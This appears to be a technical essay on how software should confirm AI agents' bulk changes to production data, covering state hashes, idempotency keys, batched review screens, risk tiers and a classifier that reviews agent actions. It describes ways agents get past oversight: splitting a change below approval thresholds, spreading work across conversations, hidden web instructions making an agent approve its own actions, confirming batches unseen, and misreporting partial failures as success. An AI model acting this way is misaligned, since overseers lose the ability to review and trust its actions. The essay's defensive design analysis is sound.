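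The impact hash may not catch this. The seventh database still has only 90 backups, because it takes months to build up 365. Setting its retention to 30 would destroy 60 of them, the same number as in the morning. If the impact calculation produces only totals, they will be the same at 6 as at 11: 234 databases changed and 3,240 backups deleted. The hash will match, and the server will destroy backups that the company now has a duty to keep.

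OpenPort therefore has an optional second hash, for the state of the data:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

H, C, t and x mean the same as before. W returns a small snapshot of the relevant data, and Zhu and colleagues call it a witness function. For each of the 234 databases, it could return the identifier, the retention setting and whether there is a legal hold. The server computes w during preflight and stores it with the draft. At 6 p.m. it takes another snapshot. The entry for the seventh database now contains "365 days, hold" instead of "90 days, no hold", so the new hash doesn't match the stored one.

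The server must then refuse the write, leave all 234 databases unchanged, and return the error code agent.precondition_failed. The agent should run preflight again and ask for a new confirmation instead of repeating the request. After seeing the new summary, the engineer can remove the seventh database and confirm the other 233, which reduces the number of deleted backups to 3,180.

This protection depends on what the snapshot includes. If it contained only retention settings, and the legal department had recorded the hold without changing the setting, the hashes would still match. A snapshot that included everything would cause needless refusals. Suppose each of the 234 databases has a 1 percent chance of some irrelevant edit during the afternoon, such as a new label, and these edits are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²³⁴, or about 90 percent. The server would therefore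 refuse most changes this large, and engineers would soon learn to confirm the next version without reading it.

As a cruder precaution, Adragent discards a proposed change if nobody confirms it within 24 hours, or within a different limit set by the customer. This helps with forgotten drafts, but the seventh hold came only three hours after the confirmation.

Even with a good snapshot, somebody could place a hold in the brief moment between the server's hash check and its write. The server can prevent this by making the check and the write a single step. Kubernetes does this for individual objects. Each object has a version identifier, and a client that replaces an object sends back the one it last read. If the object has changed since then, the server refuses the update. A client can also send a patch, which changes only certain fields, but then the server checks the version only if the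 client includes it. An instruction like "set retention to 30" fits naturally into a patch, so a developer could easily leave the version out. And because Kubernetes can't update several objects in one transaction, 100 of the 234 changes might succeed before one fails.

There is little evidence yet on how well OpenPort's state hash works. At version 0.1.0, Zhu and colleagues had specified the hash but had only planned to test it.

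### Making retries safe

If the connection drops after the server has applied a change but before its reply arrives, the agent may well send the request again. If the request was to extend retention by 23 days, a database that started at 7 days would go to 30 and then to 53.

OpenPort prevents this with the unique key that the agent attaches to each intended write. Engineers call it an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. OpenPort writes the rule as

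E(a, k) → Execution

where a is the registered application through which the agent connects, k is the key, and E looks up the record of what happened. A retry carries the same k, so the server finds the existing record and returns it.

The key is useful even for a change that looks harmless to repeat. If somebody raises a database's retention to 365 days between the first attempt and the retry, repeating "set to 30" would lower it again. With the key, the server returns the earlier success and leaves retention at 365 days.

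Idempotency keys work only if the client uses them correctly. If a model generates a new key for a retry, the server will treat the retry as a new change, so it is better for the harness to create and store the key. The opposite mistake is to reuse an old key for a different change. Under OpenPort's rule, the server would return the old result, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the new change had succeeded. The server should also compare the two payloads and report an error if they differ.

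People cause duplicates too, for example by clicking Confirm twice. Adragent says its system applies the change only once in that case. Any such system needs server records that survive a crash. The small implementation by Zhu and colleagues keeps them in memory by default, so a restart would erase them and a later retry could apply the change again.

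## How one confirmation covers many resources

Once the server has computed what a change would do to 240 databases, the software can ask the engineer to confirm each database's change separately or all 240 together. System administrators faced the same choice long before AI agents. PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell and scripting language, offers a version of each option.

### PowerShell's prompts

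A single PowerShell command can change many things, such as every file in a folder. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette advises developers to call a check named ShouldProcess for each item, just before the code that changes it. If the user runs the command with -WhatIf, PowerShell prints the operation and target for each item and skips the change. With -Confirm, it stops at each item and asks the user. "Yes", which is the default if the user presses Enter, makes this one change, and "No" skips it. After either answer, PowerShell asks about the next item. "Yes to All" makes this change and all the remaining ones without asking again, and "No to All" skips them all.

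Without either option, most commands don't prompt for confirmation. Developers rate a command's impact as low, medium or high, and by default PowerShell prompts only for high. Microsoft's *Requesting confirmation from cmdlets* reserves that rating for highly disruptive actions, such as reformatting a disk. A command that sets backup retention could easily have the default rating, medium, and would then change all 240 databases without a prompt.

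Suppose the engineer adds -Confirm. The standard prompt shows the operation and the database's name but not the old value, so the first few prompts look alike. At the fifth, the engineer chooses Yes to All, which approves that change and 235 others the engineer hasn't seen.

A more careful engineer would run the command with -WhatIf first and read all 240 lines. But if the command finds its targets with a search, the real run searches again and may find a database that wasn't in the preview. Marquette also warns that -WhatIf can fail to carry over when a script in one PowerShell module calls a function in another. Part of the "preview" may then make real changes.

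PowerShell also lets a developer treat unusual items differently by adding a further check, ShouldContinue, which always prompts the user, whatever their settings. Microsoft's *Cmdlet.ShouldContinue Method* describes it as confirming a single operation or a group of operations. The script could call it only for the six databases under legal hold, so that a Yes to All given for ordinary databases wouldn't cover them. This is a good idea, but the -Force option skips the extra prompt. An agent that writes its own commands can add -Force or leave out -Confirm, so these prompts protect a careful person at a keyboard but don't prevent an agent from acting without confirmation.

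### The best case for each design

The main advantage of confirming each resource separately is that a wrong click harms only one. Each prompt also has room for details about its resource, and the reviewer can look at the first result before deciding on the next resource. If an agent proposes to close the accounts of three large customers, it should probably ask for three separate confirmations.

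The same method works badly for 240 databases. At ten seconds each, the engineer would need 40 minutes, and people find ways to avoid that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, 80 of which involve users who had turned on automatic approval. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Since the sample includes only reports, it doesn't show how common automatic approval is among all users.

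The best argument for confirming actions as a batch is that a reviewer can compare the items. A retention period of 365 days stands out in a list with 180 databases set to 7 days, but not in a prompt of its own. Some actions are also harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may be allowed on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden, which approving actions one at a time can't reveal. For example, deleting one of three copies of a database is reasonable while the other two exist. If an agent asks about each copy separately, every request may look reasonable, but a batch that lists "3 of 3 copies" shows the reviewer that no copy would remain.

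The drawback is that one click now confirms many claims. *Toward Data Cleaning with a Target Accuracy* (2021), which is about merging different spellings of the same name, uses the term "verification set" for everything a user implicitly verifies through an action. If a user declares that three spellings in one group and four in another all refer to the same company, that action confirms twelve new pairings. Approving the retention change confirms 240 claims of the form "this database should keep its backups for 30 days", and at least six of them are false. A batched confirmation is therefore only as reliable as the reasons the screen gives for believing all the claims.

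Coding agents mostly ask for approval one command at a time. Wang and colleagues name only one example of batching in their survey: IsolateGPT, an academic system that bundles related actions to reduce prompts while keeping each action visible. Business software has taken batching further, perhaps because its users already expect to edit records in bulk.

### Turning the request into a fixed list

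A batched confirmation starts with a request in ordinary words, such as "lock all our .com domains that expire in the next 30 days". Software has to turn this request into a selector, which is a condition that picks out resources. It then has to turn the selector into a target set, which is the exact list of resources that meet the condition. Approving a selector is risky because nobody can tell from the condition alone which resources it will match.

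OpusDNS, a service for registering and managing internet domains, lets agents make such changes. OpusDNS's *Bulk operations with Jobs* explains that the agent supplies a selector and a template, which holds one set of new values for every target. Because OpusDNS's server finds the matching domains, the agent never writes out a domain name and so can't mistype one or leave one out.

The agent can request a preview without changing anything. In OpusDNS's example, the template adds a lock that stops anyone from transferring a domain to another company. The server reports 412 matching domains and lists the first ten by default, though the agent can request a different number. A total that is unexpectedly high, such as 4,127, can show that the selector is much too broad. An empty selector matches every domain in the account, and the approval prompt then describes the target as "the entire portfolio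 (no filters)".

A total helps only if the reviewer knows roughly what to expect, and it can be right even when some of the selected resources are wrong. In an example from OpusDNS's documentation, the selector is for .com domains, but one of the three sample results is acme-labs.net. This is presumably a mistake in the documentation, but it is easy to miss, even in a list of three.

OpusDNS's *MCP tools reference* reproduces the instructions its server sends to the model, which include previewing changes first and never changing many domains through a loop of single calls. If a model ignored the instruction against loops, the reviewer would get a separate approval request for each domain, which is tedious but safe. Skipping the preview would be worse, because the reviewer would have to rely on the approval prompt alone.

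The shared template also prevents accidental differences between resources. If an agent writes 240 separate calls, it can set 239 databases to 30 days and one to 3, and the reviewer has to find the odd one. With a template, the number appears once. Some changes need exceptions, and OpusDNS's *Jobs overview* describes how programs can override the template for individual domains. An override replaces the whole field, so if the template lists several contacts and one domain's override includes only a new billing contact, that domain loses the others. A review screen should therefore show every override separately.

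### Grouping the targets by what would change

To show which databases the new value would affect in the same way, the server can give each target a key made of the facts that matter, and put targets with the same key into one group. For database d, the key could be

k(d) = (current retention, new retention, legal hold or not)

The 240 databases have only three different keys: (7, 30, no), (90, 30, no) and (365, 30, yes). The engineer can read three lines, each standing for databases that would change in the same way. A confirmation screen could look like this:

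| Group | Retention | Backups permanently deleted | Selected at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 databases under legal hold** | 365 → 30 days | 2,010 | No |
| **54 databases with longer retention** | 90 → 30 days | 3,240 | No |
| **180 databases with shorter retention** | 7 → 30 days | None | Yes |

Each line expands to show the names of its databases, and the button at the bottom reads "Apply to 180 of 240". The six come first because losing them would be the most serious. Sorting the groups by size would put them at the bottom, and in an alphabetical list of 240 names they could be anywhere. Because the two destructive groups are left unselected, an engineer who clicks without reading deletes nothing.

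Other fields grouped similar changes long before agents did. *Unsupervised String Transformation Learning for Entity Consolidation* (2017) deals with duplicate records whose values differ, such as "Mary Lee" in one and "Lee, Mary" in another. The software groups all the replacements that follow the same pattern, and a person approves one group at a time. Larger groups are a better use of the person's time because each approval settles more records. In software engineering, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a tool called Critics, which summarizes similar edits with a template that the user can adjust.

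Some evidence suggests that separating changes alters how people review them. In a controlled experiment, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared programmers who reviewed a mixture of unrelated changes with others who received the changes separated. The second group opened more of the related code and worked in a more structured way. But looking at more context doesn't necessarily mean finding more mistakes, and reviewing code differs a lot from reviewing a table of settings.

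The groups also depend heavily on what the key includes. If the key included only the new value, all 240 databases would fall into one group. If it recorded only whether retention goes up or down, the six would be hidden in a group of 60. If it also included each database's exact size, it would probably produce 240 groups of one. The worst case is a missing fact, because if the six databases also kept backups for 90 days and the server hadn't looked up the legal holds, they would look exactly like the other 54.

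Even the group that looks harmless could contain a problem. The company may have promised one customer that it would erase all copies of deleted data within a week. Extending retention from 7 days to 30 on that customer's database would break the promise, even though the change deletes nothing. The group's summary would be accurate but would give the engineer no reason to open the list.

### Removing and editing single items

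The engineer should be able to remove some items from a batch and confirm the rest. Here, they could select the 54 databases, leave out the six, and confirm 234 changes. The server should then store the identifiers of those 234, because a rewritten selector such as "all databases with less than 365 days" could later match databases the engineer had never seen.

Removing an item from a proposal is harder when other items depend on it. Pimcore lets an agent propose a new folder-like parent object together with the objects inside it. An attempt to remove the parent from the proposal fails while any of those objects still depends on it. The databases don't depend on one another, so the engineer can remove any of them from the proposal.

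Companies differ in what one confirmation covers and how much control it gives over single items. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes grouped reviews for changes across several workplace applications. Contentful and Kontent.ai both sell systems for managing website text and images. Contentful's *Run AI Actions in bulk* explains how to review AI-written changes to many entries, while Farkasova's *The “show me first” pattern for high-risk operations* teaches Kontent.ai's customers how to word requests to its agent, Aiko.

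| Product | What the reviewer sees | Control over one item | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpusDNS | Number of domains and the selector; a sample if the agent runs a preview | None in the prompt; the agent has to change the selector | 1,000 domains |
| Glean | One preview card per change | Approve or skip | None given |
| Contentful | Proposed text in a diff view | Approve, decline or adjust | 200 entries |
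| Pimcore | One row per record, with the diff a click away | For updates, approve, reject or refine | 20 for new objects |
| Kontent.ai | The list and suggestions the agent returns in the chat | Ask for a different selection in another message | None given |

OpusDNS handles the largest batches but shows the reviewer the least information. Its sample approval prompt lists the command type, the number of domains and the selector, but omits the template, so the reviewer can see that 412 domains will be updated but not whether the update adds or removes the transfer lock. The preview includes the template, but not the current values.

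Glean's cards show the destination, target and content of each planned change. This suits a mixed batch, such as two emails, a calendar event and a new task, where the user needs to read every item anyway. The user can click Approve All to run the whole set, or run only the items they approve individually. For the retention request, however, the engineer would have to scroll through 240 nearly identical cards.

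In Pimcore's table, each row shows a record's path and status. The values appear only after a click on "View changes", so six unusual records would look like all the others until someone opened them. The user can select several rows and approve, reject or refine them together. For new objects, the agent can propose up to 20 in one change set, which the user reviews object by object and approves as a whole. Pimcore doesn't give a reason for the limit, but 20 objects are few enough for a person to read.

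Contentful's case shows where grouping stops being useful. A user can request translations of up to 200 entries, and the shared template is then an instruction to a model, which produces a different text for each entry. One line can't summarize 200 translations, so somebody has to read them. Contentful keeps the results for up to 7 days and lets colleagues share the work, though not at the same time. Someone with permission only to view entries can approve or adjust the suggestions, and someone with permission to edit then applies them. Contentful concludes that every change can be reviewed before it goes live, which is true, but it describes no safeguard that would stop a team from accepting all 200 unread.

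Kontent.ai's method is a habit for the user to learn. Farkasova gives the example of an update meant for 50 items that turns out to affect 75. To avoid this, the user first asks Aiko to list the matching items, checks the list, asks what Aiko would change, then tells it to proceed. For larger sets, she advises checking a sample first. This requires no engineering and would have helped with the 240 databases, provided the user asked to see the old values. But the lesson doesn't describe any code that ties the final instruction to the list the user checked. When the user writes "go ahead", they have to trust the model to act on the same items.

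### When the list changes after the preview

Suppose a colleague creates a 241st database while the engineer is reading the screen. It matches "all databases", but the engineer hasn't seen it. The software can leave it out, ask again, or include it automatically.

According to OpusDNS's *Approvals and confirmations*, the server ties each approval to a hash of the request, as OpenPort does, and includes the sorted list of matching domains in that hash. If a domain joins the list, leaves it or changes its name before the agent repeats the request with the user's approval, the server requires a new approval. Each approval works only once and expires after about five minutes. The resulting batch lists the individual domains, so a domain registered the next day isn't affected.

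The hash covers which domains will change and their new values, but OpusDNS doesn't list the current values as part of it. If a colleague edited one of the 412 domains during those five minutes, and the domain still matched the selector, the approval would remain valid even though the reviewer hadn't seen the edit. The short time limit makes this unlikely. Contentful keeps results for days and checks for such edits. If someone has changed an entry in the meantime, the reviewer can compare the suggestion with both the original and the newer version.

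With some client programs, OpusDNS also relies on the agent to ask the user for approval. Claude Code and Claude's own apps display OpusDNS's approval prompt themselves, but for Cursor, VS Code and ChatGPT, the server sends the model a token and an instruction to ask the user. The server can check that the token belongs to exactly this action, but, as OpusDNS acknowledges, it can't check that a person saw the request. An agent could therefore confirm a batch of 1,000 domains without the user seeing the request.

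Nokia made the opposite choice in its NFM-P software, which manages telecommunications networks. A bulk change in NFM-P can include thousands of objects. Nokia advises operators to regenerate the list of objects each time they run the change, so that the change reaches every object that matches at that moment. Operators can also set their preferences to turn off the confirmation message for bulk changes.

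Nokia's approach makes sense for a rule that should always hold, such as a security setting on every router, because a new router that missed the change would be a weak point. The retention request is different because its effect depends on each database's history. An engineer who wants every future database to keep backups for 30 days should approve that as a standing rule, separately from the change to the existing 240. For a one-time change, the software should leave the 241st database alone and mention it in the report, or ask again if the engineer hasn't confirmed yet.

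### When some of the changes fail

Suppose the engineer confirms the change to 234 databases, the first 100 succeed, and the next one fails because the provider is doing maintenance on it. Failures like this are normal in large batches. If each change had an independent 1 in 200 chance of failing, about 69 percent of batches of this size would have at least one failure. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a failure, and the reviewer should know this before confirming.

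If the software stops, 100 databases have the new setting and 134 have the old one. Stopping is sensible when later steps rely on earlier ones. For example, an agent that is meant to copy customer records to a new server and then delete the originals must not delete them if the copy fails. When the changes are independent, stopping leaves many of them undone because one failed.

If the software skips the failed item and continues, 233 databases have the new setting and one needs attention. By convention, PowerShell commands also skip a refused item and move on to the next. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, does the same when a program changes up to 100 of a customer's AI agents in one request. It checks the permission for each operation separately, and each operation succeeds or fails on its own.

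Rolling back returns the first 100 databases to their old settings, but it can't restore backups the provider has already deleted. It therefore helps to make the harmless changes first. If the 180 extensions are at the front of the queue and a problem stops the batch early, no backups will have been lost.

Checking every item before changing any can prevent some partial failures. When a user publishes several new objects together, Pimcore first tests each one for problems such as missing mandatory values. If one would fail, it creates none of them and identifies the object and field at fault. The check doesn't catch every problem. If two objects have the same value in a field that must be unique, Pimcore detects the conflict only while saving, when some of the objects already exist.

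OpusDNS runs each domain's change as a separate job and keeps the result. OpusDNS's *Managing batches* explains that the user can retry all the failed jobs or only those with a particular type of error. If five registrations failed because the account had run out of money, the user can add funds and retry those five without repeating others that failed because the name was unavailable. A retry through the agent needs a new approval. Canceling a batch stops only the jobs that haven't started, so the user may still have hundreds of finished changes to reverse.

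The agent's final report needs the same detail. OpusDNS marks a batch "complete" once every job has ended, whether or not it succeeded, and its documentation shows a complete batch of 150 jobs in which 5 failed. An agent that read only that word could wrongly tell the user that all 150 changes succeeded. OpusDNS's *Bulk jobs overview* describes a page where the user can see each operation and the reason for any error. For the databases, it would be useful for the agent to report that 233 were changed, one could not be changed because of maintenance, and six were left out by the engineer, and to name those seven.

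## The case for asking only about risky changes

Every confirmation takes some of a person's attention, whether it covers one database or 240. Some engineers therefore want agents to ask only when a mistake would do serious damage. On this view, an agent correcting a typo in a test record should go ahead without asking, while one about to delete a customer's backups should wait for an answer.

Asking only about risky changes saves time and may also be safer than asking about every change. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless requests in a row will probably give the forty-first less attention (approval fatigue). If so, each question about a trivial change makes the reviewer a little worse at judging the serious ones.

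### Where AWS, Microsoft and PegasusAI Studio draw the line

AWS makes this case in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice for companies that build agents. AWS warns that people who have to review every action end up approving actions without checking them. As a baseline, it recommends letting agents read data freely and requiring one reviewer for a low-risk write. It recommends a stricter check for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, such as several reviewers or a confirmation through a separate channel.

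This baseline is stricter than the warning suggests, because a person still reviews every write. AWS is more permissive in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions into three tiers. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator of medium-risk actions without waiting, and wait for approval only when an action is high-risk or irreversible. AWS thus gives two different answers for small, reversible writes, which are the writes people disagree about when they argue over whether everything needs a draft. Nobody has to wait for a reply to a notice, but it helps only if the operator reads it while they can still undo the change.

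AWS also accepts standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and the agent can repeat it without asking. It advises companies to limit each approval to a specific command, form of arguments or resource, to make it revocable, and to exclude riskier operations or have someone reconfirm them regularly. But even a narrow pattern can be dangerous. An engineer might reasonably approve "set retention to 30 days" because it lengthens one database's backup retention, and the agent could then use it to cut another database's retention from 365 days to 30.

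Microsoft researchers take a similar position in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The researchers wanted the agents to interrupt the user as little as possible, so the software asks for approval only before actions that look irreversible or harmful. Users can set it to ask before every action instead.

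In PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists use agents to build and run large computations on shared computers, whether the agent has to ask before making a change depends mostly on where the change is. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes, and at "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. At the default level, "approve", it can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders freely, but has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, where it might alter the settings that control its own permissions. It also has to ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

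Thareja and colleagues have not moved any type of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that agents can perform it reliably without correction. To collect that evidence, their software asks the user, after a failed computation has been rerun, whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. This is a sensible way to decide which confirmations to drop, but they had no answers to analyze when they wrote the paper, and most of the users so far were the developers. Their current choice of which actions need confirmation is therefore a best guess.

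### How software assigns risk, and how it gets it wrong

The simplest method is to give each tool a fixed label. In Magentic-UI, developers mark every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user before uploading a file, which is marked "always", but lets the agent scroll down a page, which is marked "never", without asking. Clicking a button is marked "maybe", because one button opens a menu and another places an order.

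Fixed labels are fast and predictable, and no text on a web page can change them. But a label applies to every use of a tool, even though the danger often depends on the data. If the label on the retention tool requires approval, the engineer is asked to approve each of the 180 harmless changes. If it doesn't, the changes to the six databases under legal hold go through without approval. Labels also cause needless questions about actions that only sound dangerous, such as deleting an empty test database.

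The server can do better with rules that use facts about the specific change, especially how many resources it affects, whether they are live or test copies, and whether its effects are reversible. AWS recommends combining these fixed properties with the context of the request, including its time and source, how often the agent has recently made requests, and any recent anomalies.

The number of resources matters because an update can be harmless on one database and dangerous on 240. Suppose a new setting takes effect only after a restart, which takes a database offline for a minute. Few customers would notice this on one database, but if the agent applies the setting to all 240 at once, the whole company goes offline. Each call is labeled low-risk and is easy to reverse, so only a rule that counts the targets would catch the problem.

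Rules can still misclassify changes if they use the wrong facts. The retention request, for example, passes a reversibility rule that checks the setting but not the backups. Because the agent was working on a staging task, a rule for live data would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if the server had looked up what the volume contained. Developers also can't write rules for dangers they haven't thought of, and few would guess that keeping backups longer could break a promise to a customer.

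A model's judgment can fill some of these gaps. For actions marked "maybe", Magentic-UI sends the proposed action and the task history to a language model, which decides only whether to ask the user, a smaller job than replacing the reviewer. The model's instructions list several reasons to ask, including effects that are hard to undo, risks to privacy or security, and consequences for other people. If any reason applies, or if the model is unsure, it should answer "yes".

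This distinguishes between the two buttons, but the model can make new kinds of mistakes. Like a human reviewer, it needs the old retention values to judge the new one. The history may also contain text from a hostile website, so AWS advises against relying on a model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent. It recommends using fixed rules for the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional addition.

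The evidence for Magentic-UI's guard is encouraging but indirect. Mozannar and colleagues ran 24 attack scenarios, and none succeeded with the default settings. Those settings also included isolated containers, a separate browser and user approval of plans, so the result doesn't show how often the guard classified actions correctly. With these protections off, hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions.

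People also disagree about what counts as risky. In a 12-user study of Magentic-UI, six users thought the software didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Two thought it asked about the right number of questions, and two preferred more questions than were strictly necessary. Those who mentioned payments wanted to be asked about them. The study was small and covered everyday web tasks, but no single setting would have suited all its users.

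### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help decide which changes to ask about. Suppose a change is wrong with probability p, and a wrong change wastes L minutes if it goes through. Asking takes the reviewer c minutes, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors.

If the agent proceeds without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the company spends c minutes on the question and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L to errors that the reviewer misses. Asking is the cheaper choice when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to

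p × d × L > c

The left side is the time that the question saves on average. Suppose 1 percent of changes are wrong, the reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, and a question takes half a minute. The table shows three possible mistakes:

| Mistake | Cost if it goes through (L) | Time saved by asking (p × d × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on one database | 10 minutes | 0.07 minutes | Proceed |
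| Lost customer records that staff must rebuild | 600 minutes | 4.2 minutes | Ask |
| Wrong setting on 240 databases, with each repaired separately | 2,400 minutes | 16.8 minutes | Ask |

With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 71 minutes. In the last case, asking would be worthwhile even if the reviewer needed ten minutes to read the batch, provided they still caught 70 percent of errors.

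If the agent improves and only 0.1 percent of its changes are wrong, asking about the customer records saves just 0.42 minutes on average, so under the rule the agent should proceed without asking. That may be right for a company that can absorb an occasional ten-hour repair. But the rule works poorly for mistakes that could close the company or destroy evidence in a lawsuit, because time saved across many changes does little to offset a loss that nobody can repair. A designer can reasonably require the agent to ask before making such changes, whatever the result of the calculation.

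The cost of asking, c, also includes any delay. For the shop that can't take payments at night, c is several hours of lost sales, so it may be better to let the agent make a reversible fix. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer, then falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action, but blocking the fix isn't obviously safe when the shop can't take payments.

The rule treats d as a constant, but d probably falls as the number of requests grows. Suppose an agent makes 10 changes a day that could each waste 600 minutes and 100 that could each waste 10 minutes. If it asks only about the first 10, the reviewer spends 5 minutes and saves 42. If it asks about all 110 and d falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the reviewer spends 55 minutes and saves 21.

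The fall to 0.3 is invented, but it shows what the two sides need to establish. Even if d stayed at 0.7, asking about everything would take 55 minutes and save only 49, so the argument about wasted time doesn't depend on fatigue. The argument about safety does depend on it, because the extra questions only waste time if d stays constant. If d falls to 0.3, the reviewer misses 70 percent of errors among the 10 serious changes instead of 30 percent, so the questions about minor changes make the company less safe.

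### A model for choosing when to ask

The cost rule applies to one change at a time, but agents often carry out long tasks in which one mistake spoils the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for deciding when to stop such a task and ask the user to check it.

The researchers began by watching eight people supervise existing agents, including ChatGPT's, on tasks such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly followed the same pattern. They looked at the result (confirm) and, if it was wrong, went back through the agent's steps to find the first error (diagnose). They then told the agent how to fix the error (correct) and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

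The model balances the cost of frequent checks against the cost of finding and repairing an old error. If the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [R(m) + V(m − 1)]

- t is the time the user needs for the check at step j.
- P(no error) is the probability that the agent got every step from i + 1 to j right. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, it is about 35 percent for ten steps.
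- V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has verified step j.
- The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could have occurred.
- R(m) is the time to diagnose the error, correct it and redo the work from step m to step j.
- V(m − 1) appears because the step before the error becomes the last one that is known to be right.

The software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backward. For each starting point, it picks the next check that gives the lowest expected time. The number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the software scheduled a check after almost every step when each step had a 70 percent chance of success, but only the final check when the chance was 99 percent.

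Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made an error at the same point both times. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 participants (81 percent) preferred them.

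The extra checks saved time mainly when the agent made an error near the start, cutting the time taken by about 29 percent. They cut it by only about 2 percent for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5 percent for errors near the end. All the trials in the comparison contained an error, so the checks would probably save less time with an agent that rarely makes one.

A more basic limitation for production data is that the study didn't test irreversible writes. The user checks the steps after the agent carries them out, so the model assumes that the agent can always repair a mistake, but an agent can't bring back deleted backups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures only time. They leave other kinds of harm, and compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, to future work.

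The model also assumes that the user recognizes an error at every check, which amounts to setting d to 1. But participants in the paper's first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. The 48 people compared the model's checks with a single check at the end, so the result supports asking more often than many agents do now, but it doesn't show that people do better with selective questions than with a question at every step.

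Participants in the study saw filling a shopping cart as trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. Users who set the risk levels may therefore judge L fairly well, since they know how much harm a mistake would do them, but misjudge p, the chance that the agent makes one.

### Splitting one change into many

An agent can get around any threshold by splitting a large change into smaller ones. If the server asks about changes to more than 20 databases, an agent can change 20 at a time, and a series of 240 single changes will never trigger the question. This can happen without an attacker or a devious model, because an agent that loops over a list splits the work automatically. If it applies the cost rule to each call, it wrongly proceeds 240 times, because asking seems to save only 0.07 minutes of expected loss per call. But the calls all come from one request, so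 if the agent misunderstood it, they are all wrong.

The usual reply is a cumulative limit, in which the server adds up related changes and applies the threshold to the total. With 0.07 minutes per change and a question that takes half a minute, the total passes the threshold at the eighth database. The server would hold that call and ask about the rest of the work, so at most seven mistakes could happen instead of 240.

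Seven may still be too many if the changes are permanent. If the six databases under legal hold are scattered at random through the list, there is about a 16 percent chance that at least one is among the first seven. A cumulative limit therefore needs a separate rule that stops any permanent deletion, even when it is the first change.

The designer also has to decide which changes to add together. If the server counts changes per conversation, an agent can avoid the limit by starting a new conversation or dividing the work among several agents. If it allows 49 changes an hour, an agent can finish all 240 in under five hours. A company-wide limit is harder to evade, but other people's ordinary work will use it up and trigger needless questions. AWS lists the frequency of requests as a warning sign, which could support a cumulative limit, but it doesn't specify a number or a period.

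For planned work, it is better to hold the calls as drafts until the agent has prepared the whole set. The server can then compute the combined impact, apply the changes if the total risk is low, and otherwise ask for confirmation once for all 240. This means a system can draft every change but ask about only some of them. However, the agent can't use the result of one write to decide on the next, so this works for a uniform change to retention but not for a repair in which each step depends on the result of the last.

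An agent could also avoid questions by getting someone to relax the rules. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (SME stands for "subject-matter expert") covers changes to agents themselves. Minor edits to an agent's instructions need only automated tests, but giving it more autonomy or changing its safeguards requires approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Raising the limit from 20 databases to 500 should require that approval too, even though it changes only one number, because the agent would no longer ask about batches between those sizes.

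## The case for letting software review the agent

Magentic-UI uses a model to decide whether to ask the user about an action. Some engineers want a model to also decide whether the action runs. A second program would read each action the agent proposes, let most through, block the dangerous ones, and send few or none to a person.

Besides not getting tired, software can answer within seconds at any hour. It also doesn't have to be very good to beat what many people do now. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and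 for those users the alternative to a software reviewer is no reviewer at all.

### What auto mode's classifier sees

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Most actions don't go through the classifier. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services. Most changes to production data would fall into this group.

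The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorized. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

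The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise it rereads the material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. A blocked agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

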